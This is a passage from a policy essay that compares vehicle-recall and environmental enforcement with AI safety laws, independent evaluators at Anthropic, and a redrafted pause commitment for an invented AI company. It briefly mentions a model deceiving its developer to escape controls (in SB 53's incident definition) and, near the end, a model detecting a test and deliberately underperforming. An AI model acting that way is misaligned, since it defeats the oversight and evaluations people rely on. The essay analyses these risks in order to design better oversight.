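Independent reports also achieve little if the regulator doesn't act on them, as with the complaints NHTSA received about stalling Cobalts. AI models may draw no complaints before a catastrophe, so the nearest substitute is a test run by someone other than the developer. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has used OpenAI's models to attack simulated networks.

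### Auditors imposed after a failure

When NHTSA penalised Hyundai and Kia for late engine recalls, it required each company to hire an independent auditor who would review its compliance with federal vehicle safety law and report directly to the agency. Hyundai's order ran for three years and Kia's for two, and the agency could extend each by a year. NHTSA also deferred $46 million of Hyundai's penalty and $27 million of Kia's, which each company would have to pay only if it failed to meet certain conditions, so a bad report from an auditor could cost it a lot of money.

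There is little evidence on whether such auditors make firms act sooner. Ford issued a record number of recalls in 2025 while under a consent order that required an independent third party, but the order also imposed other changes that may explain the recalls.

An imposed auditor also arrives only after the regulator has caught the firm once, and leaves after a few years. The firm spends more time without an auditor than with one, and it chooses its habits to suit the time without.

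### Employees who go to the regulator

An employee can tell a regulator what the firm knew and when, which customer complaints can't show. In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had worked at Hyundai for 26 years, reported the company's handling of its engine defect. In November 2021, NHTSA awarded him more than $24 million, its first whistleblower award, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021).

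According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2021), he received the maximum share, 30 percent of the $81 million the government had collected. The $81 million matches the two companies' upfront payments. The award was about 12 percent of the $210 million in penalties that NHTSA had announced.

The prospect of a reward seems to have mattered to Kim. In an interview published by Rappler, he said the compensation he expected from the American programme outweighed what he had to sacrifice in South Korea. But his case is a single success, and it can't be used to estimate how many engineers kept quiet. NHTSA had also raised the engine problem with Hyundai a year before he came forward, so his evidence may have been more useful for showing how the company behaved than for revealing the defect.

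Rewards based on a share of the penalty work only when penalties are large. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the regulator will collect a penalty. The reward would have to exceed $10 million to make reporting financially worthwhile. If the engineer receives 30 percent of the penalty, the regulator would have to collect more than $33 million.

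A whistleblower also has to know that something is wrong. For much of the time GM's committees were considering the ignition switch, few employees could have given NHTSA a full account of the problem.

### Penalties for delay and leniency for disclosure

A fixed penalty can deter short delays without deterring long ones. Suppose a recall will cost $100 million, and the firm saves about $5 million in interest for each year it waits. It sees a 5 percent chance that the regulator will prove the recall late and impose a penalty of $165 million. The expected penalty is about $8 million however long the firm waits, so the firm can expect to lose money by waiting one year but gain by waiting two. If the penalty instead grew by $165 million for each year of delay, the firm could expect to lose money however long it waited.

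The EPA's 1995 policy is the most closely studied case of leniency for early disclosure. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. Regulators, in turn, scrutinised these facilities less.

The improvement was clear among facilities with clean compliance records, but the researchers found no evidence of it among those with poor records. A regulator that relaxes inspections for every firm that discloses will therefore also relax them at the sites that most need inspecting. Facilities also chose whether to take part, so managers who were already improving safety may have been more likely to volunteer.

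In describing a project it funded, however, the EPA reports that other studies suggest the policy does not improve rates of environmental compliance. Both findings could be right, since a plant can have fewer accidental releases without following more of the rules. Studies have also produced conflicting results on whether inspections make firms more likely to report their own violations.

A regulator would have even weaker evidence for treating AI companies leniently, because they have had formal thresholds only since 2023 and it is too early to tell which of them have good records.

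### Smaller stops

A regulator or a company can also make a required stop less costly by narrowing it, as when Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued on ordinary streets. There are too few such cases to show how much this helps.

Taken too far, this makes the finding easy because it has no consequence, as with Anthropic's finding in November.

A two-step rule can avoid this. If there were reasonable doubt, the firm would limit the model to a few customers for a month while testing continued, and stronger evidence would lead to a full stop. The firm could take the first step without conceding that the danger was real. The rule would need to say what happens if the month ends without an answer, because otherwise the firm could lift the restriction with the doubt unresolved.

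### What the new AI laws add

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to give notice beforehand, so it can narrow a threshold before explaining why.

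Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require that somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reaching a dangerous capability threshold isn't an incident by itself, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply when a developer decides whether its model has reached one, which is the decision that matters most for a stop condition.

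Members of the public can report incidents too. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state will enforce from January 2027, is similar but has a stricter deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The second condition prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by postponing its determination, much as NHTSA's "should have known" standard does for recalls.

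California protects employees who warn their employer or the authorities about catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It doesn't pay them a share of the penalty, as NHTSA paid Kim, and 30 percent of the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be only $300,000. Legislators removed both whistleblower protection and a requirement for outside audits from the New York bill. California's law doesn't require outside audits either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although the state's own working group recommended requiring them.

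Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories set their own risk levels, as companies do in the American states, but the code generally calls for them to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

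| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |
| Who else can raise a concern | Members of the public | Members of the public | A panel of independent scientists, and companies that build on the model |
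| Whistleblowers | Protected, without a reward | Not protected by this law | Protected by the EU's general whistleblower law, without a reward |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an outsider decide that a model is too dangerous? | No | No | Yes, the European Commission |

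In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. A court might decide that a model had crossed the company's threshold, but only after the event. A $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer that has to publish a framework.

The AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model itself. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. This is closer to NHTSA's power to find a defect that a carmaker won't acknowledge, because the Commission would judge the risk itself and wouldn't have to accept the company's threshold. But it can act only on dangers it knows about, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

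### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic has let outsiders see some of that evidence as it emerges. In September it announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff.

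METR's evaluators followed in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also evaluating Anthropic's models.

The two main evaluators have very different finances. METR depends mostly on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code.

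Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. The company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying evaluators itself, but neither existed yet. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in categories agreed in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories, so it still makes a significant judgement in its own case. METR published its study of Anthropic's research speed with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see where evidence was missing.

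In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wanted fewer redactions. He endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A confidential review by officials could let someone other than METR check the evidence while protecting trade secrets, if the officials had the expertise to understand it.

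METR also has few people. Its autumn study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even with good access, a team that small has to choose which decisions to examine. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told a conference in October that evaluators also need relevant expertise and consistent methods, or nobody can compare their results.

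The arrangement is too new to show whether it makes Anthropic reach unwelcome findings sooner. The evaluators still can't make the determination themselves, and no law requires Anthropic to keep them. Amodei's proposed law would make them compulsory and add independent audits.

### Repairing a badly drafted commitment

Suppose an invented AI company, Larkspur, makes this promise:

> If Larkspur determines that a model could significantly assist sophisticated cyberattacks, it will pause deployment until appropriate safeguards are in place.

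Larkspur could break into half the banks in a simulated city with its new model and still release it. It could decide that the attacks weren't sophisticated, that the help wasn't significant, or that its existing safeguards were appropriate. It could also leave the question with a committee until after the release. A better version would read:

> An outside evaluator, paid by an industry fund, will test each model on 40 simulated company networks that Larkspur has not seen, with the model's safeguards switched off. The evaluator will publish the result before release and within 30 days of the end of training or of Larkspur's first use of the model in its own work, whichever comes first. If the model breaks into seven or more networks, or there is no result by the deadline, Larkspur will allow only the evaluator and Larkspur's security staff to use it. The restriction ends when the evaluator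 has a result and confirms in writing that the model, with its safeguards on, breaks into fewer than three of 40 new networks. Larkspur will give 90 days' notice of any change to this rule, and no change will apply to a model already in training. If Larkspur breaks the rule, it will forfeit $100 million held by a trustee.

Seven questions bring out the differences, and they apply equally well to a recall or a drug withdrawal.

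| Question | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Would two people with the same evidence agree on whether the trigger had occurred? | Probably not | Yes, they would count the networks |
| Would outsiders find out if the firm kept quiet? | No | Yes, the evaluator publishes the result |
| What starts the deadline, and can the firm postpone it? | There is no deadline | The end of training or first internal use, which are harder to postpone |
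| What happens if the evidence is late or unclear? | Larkspur can release the model | Larkspur must restrict the model |
| Who decides when the stop begins and ends, and what would they lose by it? | Larkspur, which would lose sales | The evaluator, which would lose nothing |
| Who can change the rule, and when? | Larkspur, at any time | Larkspur, with notice, and only for later models |
| What does the firm lose by breaking the rule? | Perhaps some of its reputation | $100 million as well |

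The trigger of seven networks out of 40 allows for luck. Suppose Larkspur considers a model dangerous if it can break into a quarter of such networks. A model with exactly that ability would break into at least ten of the 40 only 56 percent of the time, but into at least seven 90 percent of the time. The lower trigger also causes some false alarms, since a model able to break into only a tenth of such networks would reach seven about 10 percent of the time. These figures assume that success on one network doesn't make success on another more likely. If many of the networks share a weakness, the result will depend more on luck.

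The repaired version still has gaps. The simulated networks may be easier or harder to attack than real ones, and a model that detects the test may deliberately underperform. Larkspur could also choose to forfeit the $100 million deposit if releasing the model on time were worth, say, $400 million to the company, so the deposit has to grow with the value of the models it covers.
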